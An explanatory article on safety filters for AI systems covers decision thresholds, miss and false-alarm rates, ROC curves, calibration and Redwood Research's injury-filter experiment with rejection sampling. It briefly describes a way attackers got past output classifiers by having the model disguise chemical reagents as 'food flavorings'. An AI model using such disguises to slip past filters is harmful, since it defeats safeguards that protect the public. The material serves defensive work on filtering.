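# Filtering with a low decision threshold as a defence against rare classifier failures

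## What a filter does and the two ways it can be wrong

Many AI systems run behind a filter, a separate check on what users send in or what the system is about to send out. The filter uses a classifier, a model that reads an item, such as a prompt or an answer, and returns a numerical score. A fixed rule compares the score with a threshold and then allows or blocks the item. The operator can change the threshold at any time without retraining. Setting it very low is perhaps the simplest defence against the rare harmful item that the classifier fails to recognise, but it also blocks more harmless items.

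*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), a small study of a filter called Jev, uses the simplest form of the rule. Jev estimates the probability that a prompt is harmful and blocks any prompt that scores 0.5 or more from reaching the large language model (LLM). The study also tried a more complex rule. Prompts that scored below 0.3 went straight to the LLM, and the filter blocked those that scored 0.9 or more. For scores in between, the LLM wrote an answer, Jev scored the answer too, and the system released it only if that score was below 0.5.

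Filters on commercial chatbots are more elaborate but end with the same rule. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It has one classifier for the prompt and another for the answer. While the LLM is writing, the answer classifier estimates at every token (a word or a piece of one) the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. The system cuts the answer off once the estimate passes the threshold. Because the system cannot undo a cut, whether it cuts an answer off depends on the highest score the answer reaches at any token, and a long answer has more chances to reach a high one.

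Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers could get past this design by having the LLM disguise its answer, for instance by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings", so that the answer looked harmless on its own. The newer filter scores the answer together with its prompt. An "item" may therefore be a prompt, an answer or a whole exchange, and an error rate for one may not hold for the others.

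### Which way is strict

If the score is the estimated probability that an item is harmful, lowering the threshold makes the filter stricter, so it blocks more items.

Some classifiers estimate the probability of safety instead, so a higher threshold makes the filter stricter. Blocking everything with a harm score of 0.05 or more is the same rule as allowing only what has a safety score above 0.95, and tightening that filter to 0.99 means raising the threshold. Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, used both conventions for a filter it built to keep injuries out of machine-written stories. The team at first set the threshold on the probability that a text was safe. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) sets it on the injury score, so the most conservative threshold is the lowest one. A "threshold of 0.99" could therefore mean a very strict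 filter or one that blocks almost nothing, depending on which score it applies to.

A classifier's score can be read as a probability only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that 5% of the items that score 0.05 are harmful, and likewise for every other score. Many classifiers are not calibrated. A filter built on an uncalibrated classifier still works, because it only has to compare each score with a threshold, but that threshold has no meaning for any other classifier. A threshold of 0.01 on one filter may block less than a threshold of 0.2 on another.

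### The two errors and their denominators

Someone has to define "harmful" before anyone can count a filter's errors. Sharma and colleagues do this with a written list of permitted and restricted content, which they call a constitution. For chemical weapons, the list permits explanations of high-school chemistry but not of how to purify restricted chemicals. Redwood paid contractors to label each text. An error is a disagreement between the filter and such labels, so problems caused by a vague definition of harm will later look like faults in the classifier.

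By a habit that comes from medical testing, "positive" means harmful, as a test is positive for a disease. A false negative, or miss, is a harmful item that the filter lets through. A false positive, or false alarm, is a harmless item that it blocks. Each has its own rate:

- False negative rate (FNR) = misses ÷ all harmful items
- False positive rate (FPR) = false alarms ÷ all harmless items
- Base rate = harmful items ÷ all items, before any filtering

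The FNR is calculated only from harmful items and the FPR only from harmless ones, so neither changes when harmful items become rarer, as long as the kinds of harmful and harmless items stay the same. This is useful because researchers rarely test on anything like ordinary traffic. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* uses 970 prompts, of which 720 are harmful, a base rate of 74% that no ordinary chatbot sees. The 720 are the denominator of the FNR, and the other 250 are the denominator of the FPR. Those 250 come from XSTest, whose safe prompts resemble dangerous ones on the surface, so a filter will tend to have a higher FPR on them than on everyday questions.

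Some published rates use a different denominator. Cunningham and colleagues report a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic, which is the share of *all* exchanges that the filter flagged, including harmful ones. When nearly all traffic is harmless, the FPR cannot be much above the refusal rate, so the refusal rate is a fair estimate of the FPR. It contains no information about the FNR.

### Ten items by hand

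Here are ten invented items in order of score. Four are harmful, so the base rate is 40%. That is far higher than in most real traffic, but it makes the example easy to count.

| Item | Score | True label |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.96 | harmful |
| B | 0.81 | harmful |
| C | 0.62 | harmless |
| D | 0.55 | harmful |
| E | 0.30 | harmless |
| F | 0.12 | harmless |
| G | 0.08 | harmful |
| H | 0.04 | harmless |
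| I | 0.02 | harmless |
| J | 0.01 | harmless |

With the threshold at 0.5, the filter blocks A, B, C and D. Three of them are harmful and C is a false alarm. Of the six items that pass, five are harmless and G is a miss. The FNR is one in four and the FPR one in six. The same count at a looser and a stricter threshold gives this:

| Threshold | Harmful, blocked | Harmful, allowed (miss) | Harmless, blocked (false alarm) | Harmless, allowed | FNR | FPR |
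|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 25% | 17% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0% | 50% |

Item G scores lower than three harmless items, so no threshold can catch it without blocking all three. The improvement also comes in jumps. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 blocks two harmless items, E and F, without catching any more harmful ones. Lowering it to 0.08 catches G, the last harmful item in the sample, though ten items are weak evidence about what other items would score.

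The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve shows the trade-off between the two error rates across all thresholds. The horizontal axis is the FPR, the vertical axis is the share of harmful items caught (1 − FNR), and each threshold gives one point. The three thresholds in the table give the points (0%, 50%), (17%, 75%) and (50%, 100%). The full curve starts at the bottom left, with the threshold above every score. As the threshold drops past each item, the curve moves up by a quarter if the item is harmful and right by a sixth if it is harmless. For these ten items, it goes up twice for A and B, right for C, up for D, right twice for E and F, up for G, and then right three times to the top right corner.

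Reaching either end of the curve doesn't require a classifier. A threshold of zero blocks everything, so the FNR is 0% and the FPR is 100%. A threshold above the highest possible score blocks nothing, so the FNR is 100% and the FPR is 0%. A filter that tosses a coin for each item blocks, on average, half of the harmful items and half of the harmless ones. Because blocking everything guarantees zero misses, a claim of zero misses means little unless the FPR is reported with it.

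The operating point is the point on the curve at which an operator runs the filter. Lowering the threshold moves it up and to the right along the curve, so the filter catches more harmful items but also raises more false alarms. The curve changes only if the classifier gets better or worse, or the items change. It depends only on the order of the scores, so an uncalibrated classifier can have an excellent curve.

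### What happens to a blocked item

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the system does next. The simplest response is to refuse, so a person with a harmless question gets no answer or, in the design of Sharma and colleagues, an answer that breaks off partway.

A system that filters its own outputs can also discard a blocked output and sample new ones until the filter accepts one. This is called rejection sampling, and Ziegler and colleagues used it for their stories. A false alarm then takes some extra computing time and perhaps leads to a slightly duller sentence, but the reader never sees that an output was blocked. The method needs a task with many acceptable outputs. If everything the model can write for a prompt scores above the threshold, the sampling never ends, so Ziegler and colleagues allowed 100 attempts in their quality comparison and counted a prompt with no accepted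 text as a loss for the filter. Rejection sampling also doesn't help when the filter blocks a user's prompt, because the system can't sample a different prompt.

A system can also hand a flagged request to a weaker model. Anthropic does this with its most capable public models, as its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains. Classifiers check every request to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. Questions about offensive hacking techniques may go to Claude Opus 4.8, and flagged questions in biology and chemistry may go to Claude Opus 5. The user sees a notice about the switch and a label on the answer. This approach makes sense if the danger comes from abilities that only the stronger model has. Someone with an innocent question then gets a somewhat worse answer instead of none, although the weaker model has its own safeguards, which may also block the request.

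One product can mix these responses. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the system sends flagged hacking requests to Opus 4.8 instead but blocks outright any attempts to extract Opus 5's internal reasoning.

### When one miss may be a catastrophe

How low the threshold should be depends on how harmful a miss would be. Course material from EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, gives the example of a screening test. Missing a disease may be far worse than alarming a healthy person, so the tester accepts a lower threshold and more false alarms. Which error is worse depends on the application and can't be determined from the classifier alone.

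Ziegler and colleagues define an extreme case, the high-stakes setting, in which the aim is to perform well on average at the intended task while avoiding even a single catastrophic failure in deployment. Without the requirement on average performance, the problem would be trivial, since a system whose filter blocks everything never fails catastrophically. In their experiment, an injury to a character stands in for the catastrophe, and human raters judge whether the filtered stories are as good as the unfiltered ones.

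They also assume that people can recognise a catastrophic output when they see one, but cannot check every output. Labellers might examine a few tens of thousands of outputs during training, while a deployed system might produce hundreds of millions. The classifier is a cheap substitute for a careful human reader, and it will make mistakes that the reader would not.

In the ten-item example, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.05 stops G but also blocks two more harmless items, E and F. That isn't worthwhile if G is a rude joke, but if G is a working route to a nerve agent, most people would readily give up E and F, and H, I and J too if necessary. Anthropic gives a similar reason for the filters on Fable 5, saying that without strong safeguards, users could use the model for large-scale cyberattacks or bioweapons. It calls the blocking "intentionally broad".

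Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who proposed the Redwood project and sat on the laboratory's board, expressed the project's reliability goal in nines. A filter with two nines catches 99% of harmful items. One with four nines catches 99.99%, so it still lets through a hundred of every million harmful items. He wanted no false negatives if possible, and otherwise as many nines as the team could get, far beyond four and far beyond what machine learning usually attempts. His standard was that the system would probably never fail catastrophically, even over many times more inputs than it was trained on and even if the inputs shifted in an unlucky way.

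In return he would accept a fairly high FPR. He says most inputs in practice are "obviously safe". If the classifier gives them scores close to zero, they pass even a very strict threshold. The false alarms then fall on the inputs that look riskiest, where making a model behave cautiously does little harm. He would accept many more false alarms on unfamiliar kinds of input, where the system would act cautiously until its developers had retrained it.

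This reasoning assumes that harmless inputs look harmless, but some people's don't. Virologists, for example, routinely ask questions that resemble dangerous ones. The classifiers on Fable 5 catch a large fraction of biology questions that have both peaceful and harmful uses, and Anthropic for now recommends against using the model for professional biology research or drug development. Because there are so few of these researchers, their false positives would barely raise an FPR averaged over all users.

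## Working out how much a filter lowers the failure rate

How often a harmful item reaches someone depends on both the filter's error rates and how common harmful items are before filtering. Suppose a million items arrive with a base rate of 1 in 1,000, and the filter has an FNR of 5% and an FPR of 2%. The filter lets through 50 of the 1,000 harmful items and 979,020 of the 999,000 harmless ones. About 1 in 19,600 of the 979,070 items delivered is therefore harmful.

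The same count in general terms gives the failure rate after filtering:

failure rate = (base rate × FNR) ÷ (base rate × FNR + (1 − base rate) × (1 − FPR))

The numerator is the share of all items that are harmful and pass. The denominator is the share of all items that pass, harmful or harmless. When harmful items are rare, 1 − base rate is almost 1 and the harmful items add almost nothing to the denominator, which leaves a simpler formula:

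failure rate ≈ base rate × FNR ÷ (1 − FPR)

For the million items, the approximation gives 5.10 in 100,000 and the exact formula gives 5.11. The approximation is poor when harmful items are common. In the ten-item example, with a base rate of 40% and a threshold of 0.5, it gives 12%, while the true figure is one in six, or 17%.

Nearly all of the gain comes from lowering the FNR. In the example, cutting the FNR from 5% to 2.5% halves the failure rate, while cutting the FPR from 2% to 1% lowers it by only about 1% of its value. A high FPR raises the failure rate, because false alarms remove harmless items from the filter's output while the missed harmful items stay in. At an FPR of 50%, the failure rate is twice what it would be with no false alarms, and at 90% it is ten times as high.

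Lowering the threshold therefore cuts the failure rate by a somewhat smaller factor than it cuts the FNR. For example, if a stricter setting cuts the FNR tenfold, to 0.5%, and raises the FPR to 30%, the failure rate falls from 5.1 to 0.7 in 100,000, about a sevenfold improvement. Occasionally, a lower threshold raises the failure rate. In the ten-item example, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 only adds false alarms, so the failure rate rises from one in six to one in four.

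Whether that rise matters depends on what the system does with a blocked item. If it refuses, the number of harmful items it delivers per million requests is a million × base rate × FNR, and false alarms don't change that number. If it replaces each blocked output with a new one, it delivers a million outputs whatever the FPR, and the relevant measure is the share of them that is harmful.

A filter multiplies the odds of harm (harmful items ÷ harmless items) by FNR ÷ (1 − FPR), which is the slope of the line from the operating point to the top right corner of the ROC plot. A filter that removes items at random has a slope of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged.

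### A filter for injuries in fan fiction

Redwood Research started work on its injury filter in August 2021, and Ziegler and colleagues presented the results at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in 2022. Both models are tiny by 2026 standards, but the experiment is still a good worked example because the researchers measured almost everything in the formula.

A generator reads three sentences from a piece of fan fiction and writes one more, called the completion. The completion counts as injurious if it introduces a new injury to a living person or animal, or reveals that an injury already in the story is worse than it seemed. The injury must be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. Illness and death also count as injuries.

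The generator was GPT-Neo-2.7B, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, which the team trained further on fan fiction. The classifier was a version of DeBERTa V3 with 304 million parameters, trained on 166,210 snippets that contractors had labelled, each a prompt with its completion. Few random snippets contain an injury, so the team picked training snippets by rules of thumb, such as looking for the word "sliced" near a weapon with no mention of food. This raised the injurious share to 10%, and the team then repeated the injurious snippets up to five times to make them a larger part of the training data. Snippets that a labeller had marked "Unsure" counted as injurious in training.

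For the test, Ziegler and colleagues drew 100,033 new snippets at random from their stories and generator. Two people labelled each snippet, and a third settled the 391 disagreements. In the final labels, 2,447 snippets were injurious, a base rate of 2.4%. Because the sample was random, this is also the generator's failure rate with no filter.

The team tested four classifiers. The baseline learned only from ordinary story snippets. For the other three, the team replaced some of that data with adversarial examples, adding one more kind each time. It ran every classifier at about the strictest threshold that the quality of the stories allowed.

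| Training data | Threshold | Misses among 2,447 | Estimated failures per 100,000 | 95% interval | Preference for filtered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story snippets only (baseline) | 0.0017 | 2 | 3.0 | 0 to 7.0 | 49.3% |
| Plus hand-written adversarial examples | 0.0021 | 3 | 4.9 | 0 to 10.0 | 49.6% |
| Plus machine paraphrases of those | 0.0017 | 2 | 3.4 | 0 to 8.0 | 49.2% |
| Plus rewrites made with a software tool | 0.0018 | 2 | 2.2 | 0 to 5.6 | 49.4% |

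The difference between two and three misses is far too small to rank the classifiers. The baseline did notably well with only ordinary training data and a very low threshold.

A score of just 0.2% was enough to block a completion, but the scores were poor estimates of probability. Redwood Research described an early version of the classifier as "extremely uncalibrated", with a score of 10% corresponding to a much lower real chance of injury.

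The baseline's result is easy to check by hand. Ziegler and colleagues report that their filters rejected about 30% of random snippets. Almost all of the 2,447 injurious snippets are among those, and taking them out leaves an FPR of about 28%. Of the 97,586 harmless snippets, then, about 72% passed, along with two harmful ones:

2 ÷ (2 + 97,586 × 0.72) ≈ 2.85 in 100,000

The exact FPR makes little difference to the estimate, which would be 2.75 in 100,000 at an FPR of 25.5% and 3.1 in 100,000 at 33%. Both figures are close to the published estimate of 3.0, which the team reached by a more careful method.

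Filtering with the baseline classifier cut the failure rate about 800-fold, from 2.4% to 0.003%. The classifier missed only one injurious snippet in 1,224, so the improvement would have been larger if it had not also rejected some safe snippets.

Ziegler and colleagues judged one of those two misses clearly injurious because it mentions that a character called Alex has died. The other tells someone to remember their "past life", which technically implies a death but is far from describing an injury. With a slightly narrower definition of injury, the baseline would have had only one miss, which would have halved its failure rate.

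### Why the same filter rejects more when it can try again

The check above uses one random completion for each prompt and measures what share of the completions that pass the filter are harmful. Redwood's system instead used rejection sampling, which changes how often the filter rejects and how often it fails.

Ziegler and colleagues found that the filters that rejected about 30% of random snippets rejected 50–60% of the generator's completions during rejection sampling, with the same classifier and threshold. The gap comes from a minority of prompts, such as fight scenes, for which the filters reject most completions.

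Suppose that for nine prompts in ten the classifier accepts 80% of completions, and that for the remaining one it accepts only 10%. Someone who draws one completion per prompt will see this share rejected:

1 − (0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.10) = 27%

With rejection sampling, an easy prompt needs 1 ÷ 0.80 = 1.25 draws on average and a hard one needs 1 ÷ 0.10 = 10. Nine easy prompts and one hard one therefore take 11.25 + 10 = 21.25 draws, and the hard prompt uses nearly half of the computing. Ten of the draws are accepted and the other 11.25, or 53%, are rejected.

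Hard prompts matter even more for the failure rate. Ziegler explained in an interview with Daniel Filan that a prompt that leads to many injuries may need 20 draws, and each draw is another chance for an injury to get past the classifier (Filan, *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*). A random sample of single completions hides this effect because hard prompts rarely get a completion accepted and so hardly appear among the accepted snippets, whereas in use every prompt gets an answer.

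The toy case shows how large the error can be. Let 1 in 100,000 completions of an easy prompt be harmful and still pass the filter, and let 1 in 1,000 completions of a hard prompt do so. Among single random completions that pass, the harmful share is

(0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.1 × 0.001) ÷ 0.73 ≈ 15 in 100,000

With rejection sampling, a hard prompt ends in a harmful completion 0.001 ÷ 0.10 = 1% of the time, because the filter accepts 10% of its completions and 0.1% are both accepted and harmful. For an easy prompt, the rate is 0.00001 ÷ 0.80 = 0.00125%. Across all prompts, the rate is about 101 in 100,000, nearly seven times the naive figure.

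More generally, suppose the classifier accepts a random completion of a given prompt with probability *a*, and a random completion is both harmful and accepted with probability *h*. The system delivers a harmful completion on the first draw with probability *h*, on the second with probability (1 − *a*)*h*, and so on. These probabilities sum to *h* ÷ *a*. The system's failure rate is the average of *h* ÷ *a* over prompts, whereas the simple formula gives the average of *h* divided by the average of *a*. The two are equal if *a* is the same for every prompt. If prompts with lower acceptance probabilities have higher failure rates, the simple formula underestimates the system's failure rate.

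### Weighting the prompts

To correct for this, Ziegler and colleagues gave each prompt a weight of 1 ÷ *a*. A prompt with an acceptance probability of 10% is ten times less likely to appear among the accepted snippets than it should be, so each appearance counts ten times. They estimated *a* by generating 100 further completions for a prompt and counting how many the classifier accepted. The estimated failure rate is then

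estimated failure rate = total weight of accepted harmful snippets ÷ total weight of all accepted snippets

As printed in the paper, both totals include the whole test set, which would count every injurious snippet as a failure, even the 2,445 the baseline caught. The estimator makes sense only if the totals include only accepted snippets.

In the toy case, an accepted snippet from an easy prompt has a weight of 1.25 and one from a hard prompt has a weight of 10. Per 100,000 test snippets, easy prompts contribute 0.9 accepted harmful snippets on average and hard prompts contribute 10. These harmful snippets have a total weight of 1.125 + 100, or about 101. All accepted snippets together have a total weight of about 100,000, so the estimate is about 101 in 100,000, which is correct.

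Labelling the filtered outputs themselves would have been more direct, but it would have taken four times as many labels, one set for each classifier. With the weights, the team could use one labelled set of unfiltered snippets for all four. Ziegler told Filan there was also a less principled reason, which was that the team had already collected its labels when it noticed that the plain calculation did not estimate the right quantity.

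For the baseline, the weighted estimate of 3.0 in 100,000 is almost the same as the simple one. The total weight of the accepted snippets should be close to 100,000, so the two misses must have a combined weight of about 3. This means they came from ordinary prompts, for which the classifier accepted roughly two thirds of completions.

That may be partly luck. The weights in the test ranged from 1 to 100, and one more miss on a prompt with a weight of 100 would have raised the estimate from 3 to about 100 in 100,000. Ziegler and colleagues warn that their intervals probably understate the uncertainty, because a sample with so few misses could easily have left out a handful on heavily weighted prompts, which would make the true failure rate substantially higher.

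Someone who runs a filter with rejection sampling should therefore ask for the weighted figure. The unweighted formula is correct for a filter that refuses instead of resampling, because the system samples only one response per prompt and hard prompts mostly end in a refusal.

### What redrawing costs

If the filter rejects 50–60% of completions, the system generates an average of 2 to 2.5 completions for each one it delivers and runs the classifier on all of them. This takes little compute for one-sentence completions from a small model, but for long answers from a large model it would more than double the compute needed for each answer, and users would wait longer.

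The number of draws needed also varies greatly between prompts. A prompt with an acceptance probability of 5% needs 20 draws on average, and one with 1% needs 100. With Redwood's limit of 100 draws, about 1 in 170 prompts with an acceptance probability of 5% gets no completion, and more than a third of those with 1% get none. In the final quality test, between 3 and 13 of the 5,000 prompts got no completion, depending on the classifier.

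Redwood Research pointed out that if the classifier rejects 99 completions and accepts the hundredth, it may be unusually likely to be wrong about the hundredth. The system could make the threshold stricter with each rejection. That would lower the failure rate on the prompts with the largest weights, but more of those prompts would end with no completion.

Another way to save computation is to change the generator to propose fewer completions that the filter will reject. In its summary of the project, Redwood Research suggested training the generator by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good outputs, until 99.9% of its proposals were safe. The classifier could then be an extra output of the same network and share most of its computation with the generator. The team guessed that filtering might add only 0.1% to the computation needed, but it had not built such a system. In an update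 to the summary, the team said it no longer completely stands by its claims on this and related questions.

### Filtering as conditioning

Rejection sampling sets the probability of every rejected completion to zero and multiplies the probability of every accepted one by 1 ÷ *a*, where *a* is the probability that the filter accepts a completion sampled from the model. Statisticians call this conditioning on acceptance. If one accepted completion was twice as likely as another before filtering, it still is afterwards.

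Filtering makes each harmful completion that the classifier misses more likely, by a factor of one over the share of completions that the filter accepts. When harmful completions are rare, that share is almost exactly 1 − FPR, which is why 1 − FPR is in the denominator of the failure-rate formula.

Conditioning also makes it easy to state how far a filter has moved the model. A standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It takes the ratio between a completion's probability after filtering and its probability before, and averages the logarithm of that ratio over the completions that the filtered system produces. Here the ratio is 1 ÷ *a* for every one of them, so for a given prompt

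KL divergence = log(1 ÷ *a*) = −log(*a*)

With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.22 at an acceptance probability of 80%, 0.69 at 50% and 2.3 at 10%. It is zero for a filter that accepts everything and grows without limit as the acceptance probability falls towards zero.

Ziegler and colleagues used this measure to choose among versions of each classifier. They trained 25 versions on each of the four kinds of training data, using five learning rates and five random starting points. They compared the versions at thresholds that limited the divergence to 0.5 and kept the one with the lowest FNR on a mix of ordinary and adversarial snippets. An early test had found no significant loss of quality at that divergence. If every prompt had the same acceptance probability, a divergence of 0.5 would mean accepting 61% of completions.

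The divergence is convenient because it can be calculated from how often the classifier accepts, without human judgement. But an average can hide prompts for which the classifier rejects most completions. The toy case above has an average divergence of 0.43, within the team's limit, even though the classifier rejects 90% of completions for a tenth of the prompts. The divergence also doesn't depend on which completions the filter removes, so it is the same whether the filter removes the dullest 30% or the best 30%.

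### Why the stories stayed almost as good

The team's human raters judged whether the discarded completions were good. The team measured quality by how often the raters preferred a filtered completion to an unfiltered one for the same prompt, with ties counting as half. A score of 50% means filtering caused no loss of quality.

For its final check, the team drew 5,000 prompts for each classifier. If the classifier accepted the unfiltered completion as well as the filtered one, the team scored the pair as a tie without showing it to anyone. Redwood Research explained that when both completions would pass the filter, they are draws from the same distribution, and either process could just as easily have produced the other's completion. Comparing them can't reveal a loss of quality, so paying someone to judge them would be a waste.

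The filtered completions scored between 49.2% and 49.6%. About 70% of unfiltered completions pass the filter and score 50% by construction, so nearly all of the shortfall must come from the other 30%. In those pairs, where the filter blocked the generator's original completion, the replacement scored about 48%, which means it was almost as likely to win as to lose.

The injury filter's text scored about 49% for quality, close to the 50% it would have scored if the filter had removed 30% of completions at random. If the filter had always removed the best 30% of completions for each prompt, the score would have been only 35%. The filter threw away many harmless sentences, but these were not noticeably better than the ones it kept.

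Before this final check, the team used a cheaper version of the test to compare thresholds. Contractors judged between 4 and 100 pairs of unfiltered completions for each prompt. For any classifier and threshold, the team could check how often the completions that would pass the filter had won their comparisons. The same judgements gave an estimate for every threshold, and the 5,000-prompt test confirmed that the estimates were about right.

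The task itself made it possible to filter strictly with little loss of quality. A story can continue in many ways, most of them without an injury, so a replacement is nearly always available. Most prompts also made injuries easy to avoid. Redwood Research estimated early on that fewer than 1% of random fan-fiction excerpts are at all likely to continue with an injury. A quality score averaged over random prompts therefore mostly reflects these easy cases. Using only prompts whose original stories continued with an injury would have been a harder test of the filter.

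Ziegler and colleagues doubt that the result holds for every important task. They think a filter could plausibly reject half of the candidates on most open-ended writing tasks without serious damage, as long as avoiding the catastrophe doesn't conflict strongly with doing the task well. Filan gave Ziegler the contrasting example of Go, where a player has to steer narrowly towards a win and can't pick freely among many reasonable moves. Ziegler agreed, and guessed that a filter on such a task could not be as strict without a significant loss of performance.

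The quality test may also have been lenient in other ways. It judged one sentence at a time, and Ziegler expected that a longer story built from filtered sentences would become rather boring. The team had also trained the generator mostly on stories about Alex Rider, a teenage spy, through an accident of alphabetical order, and it tended to bring him into other people's stories. Ziegler accepted that this might have lowered the standard that the filtered text had to match.

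## Choosing the threshold

Ziegler and colleagues ran their injury filters at thresholds of about 0.002, but that number isn't right for every filter. An operator can choose a threshold based on how bad each kind of error is, a limit on false alarms, a limit on misses, or the quality of what the filter lets through. Which method is practical depends mostly on what the operator knows.

### Weighing a miss against a false alarm

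Suppose an item is harmful with probability *p*. Blocking it is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, and that mistake costs c_FP. Allowing it is a mistake with probability *p*, and that one costs c_FN. On average, blocking costs no more than allowing when

(1 − *p*) × c_FP ≤ *p* × c_FN

which is the same as

*p* ≥ c_FP ÷ (c_FP + c_FN)

The right-hand side is the threshold, which is 0.5 if the two errors are equally bad and 0.01 if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Elkan (2001) points out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that it can therefore be rational to refuse a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate.

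Both costs are differences. c_FP is how much worse it is to block a harmless item than to allow it, and c_FN is how much worse it is to allow a harmful item than to block it. Elkan shows how easy this is to get wrong with the cost table from a dataset of German loan applicants. The table assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a good borrower and 0 to refusing a bad one, although the bank's cash is the same after either refusal.

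The best threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. Choosing a threshold *t* implies that a miss is (1 − *t*) ÷ *t* times as bad as a false alarm. One of the injury filters used a threshold of 0.0018, which implies that a miss is about 550 times as bad. That seems high for a bruise in a fan-fiction story and very low for a working route to a nerve agent. The calculation assumes that the scores are calibrated, and Redwood's were not.

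The same rule can be expressed as a slope on the ROC curve. The average cost per item is

base rate × FNR × c_FN + (1 − base rate) × FPR × c_FP

Lowering the threshold raises both the FPR and the share of harmful items caught. It is worth doing as long as the curve rises more steeply than

(1 − base rate) × c_FP ÷ (base rate × c_FN)

In the ten-item example, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.08 catches G but also blocks E and F, which are harmless. The curve rises by a quarter and moves right by a third, a slope of 0.75. With a base rate of 40%, lowering the threshold is worthwhile if a miss is more than twice as bad as a false alarm, because the filter blocks two more harmless items to stop one more harmful one.

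The slope version needs a base rate, but it doesn't need calibrated scores because it uses error rates the operator has measured. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and a lower threshold would raise the false positive rate from 0.5% to 1% and catch another 2% of harmful requests. Per million requests, the filter would block two more harmful ones and about 5,000 more harmless ones. The change is worthwhile if a miss is more than 2,500 times as bad as a false alarm.

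Some standard methods for choosing a threshold implicitly assume how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) chooses what it calls the optimal threshold by maximising the Youden index, which is the share caught minus the FPR. The maximum is where the ROC curve's slope is 1. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, that threshold is the best choice only if a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm.

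The calculation changes if the system has a third option, such as asking a person to check the item. Suppose a false alarm has a loss of 1, a miss 550 and a check 0.1, and the checker is always right. A check then has the lowest expected loss for every item with a probability of harm between about 0.0002 and 0.9. Statisticians call this a reject option, because the classifier does not classify those items.

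### Why calibration matters most near zero

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester groups predictions by the classifier's confidence in its verdict and, for each group, finds the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct verdicts. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of nine open guard models, which are language models trained as filters. The lowest average ECE was 14.4% on prompts and 11.4% on answers, and they consider anything above 10% poor. Most of the errors came from overconfidence. On prompts disguised to get past safeguards, a guard called WildGuard had an ECE of 34.9% even though it classified well, with an F1 score (a combined measure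 of misses and false alarms) of 92.8%. Newer guards have not solved the problem. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the lowest average ECE was 8.75%, and two of the strongest classifiers had less reliable confidence estimates.

A low ECE doesn't guarantee that a very low threshold will work as expected, because a small absolute error in scores near zero can greatly change the number of false alarms per harmful item caught. Suppose a classifier gives a score of 0.002 to a large group of items of which only 1 in 20,000 is harmful. The gap is less than 0.2 percentage points, so the classifier still looks well calibrated. But a threshold of 0.0018 blocks the whole group, which produces about 20,000 false alarms for each harmful item caught, compared with about 500 if the scores were accurate.

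Ordinary training does little to make these low scores accurate. Ziegler and colleagues note that cross-entropy, the standard training loss, rewards a classifier as much for raising an injurious snippet's score from 50% to 100% as for raising it from 1% to 2%. With a threshold of 2%, only the change from 1% to 2% affects the filter's decision. The team devised loss functions meant to account for this better, but the resulting classifiers behaved much like the others.

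Training data can also distort the scores, because developers often include far more harmful examples than real traffic contains. Elkan gives a correction for this. In terms of odds (the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm), it is

corrected odds = odds from the score × (odds of harm in real traffic ÷ odds of harm in training)

A classifier may be trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless items and then used where only 1 item in 1,000 is harmful. A score of 0.9 then means odds of 9 to 1 in training but 9 to 999 in use, a probability of about 0.9%. An operator who wants to block every item with a true probability of harm of at least 0.18% should set the threshold on the raw score at 0.64, even though that looks lenient.

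For Redwood's baseline classifier, injurious snippets made up 10% of the training data before repetition. If the team repeated each of them five times, their share rose to about 36%, compared with 2.4% in the random test. The correction then turns the threshold of 0.0017 into a probability of about 1 in 13,000. This estimate is rough, because some snippets may have been repeated fewer times and the correction assumes that each class had the same mix of snippets in training as in the test. The mix probably differed, because Redwood picked its training snippets with rules of thumb.

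Temperature scaling, a common fix for overconfidence, divides the classifier's raw outputs by a constant before converting them to probabilities. Liu and colleagues found that it helped only partly. For example, WildGuard's average expected calibration error (ECE) on prompts fell from 14.4% to 14.0%. For a filter with two possible verdicts, temperature scaling also ranks items in the same order as before, so the ROC curve doesn't change. *ProbGuard* (2026) changes the training instead. It uses sampling to estimate how likely an LLM's answer is to turn out harmful, then trains the guard on that estimate rather than a yes-or-no label.

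Some classifiers give so few intermediate scores that their thresholds are hard to adjust. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) tested a guard that reasons before giving its verdict and found 99.8% of its scores at zero or one. When the researchers limited false alarms to 1%, the guard's recall fell to about a tenth of its usual level. A guard that gave only a label had smoother scores, which left room to adjust the threshold. Its expected calibration error was 4.3%, which temperature scaling cut to 1.5%.

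If a classifier ranks items well but its probabilities are wrong, Elkan advises finding the best threshold by experiment. The operator then needs labelled data, and needs a lot of it if the threshold is very low. If 1 in 555 items near the threshold is harmful, someone would have to label about 5,500 of them to find ten harmful ones.

### Setting a false-alarm budget

Many operators can't quantify the harm of a miss but know how many wrongly refused customers they can accept. They can set a maximum FPR and catch as many harmful items as possible within it. This is the Neyman–Pearson approach, which comes from hypothesis testing. For a single classifier, it means lowering the threshold until the FPR reaches the limit.

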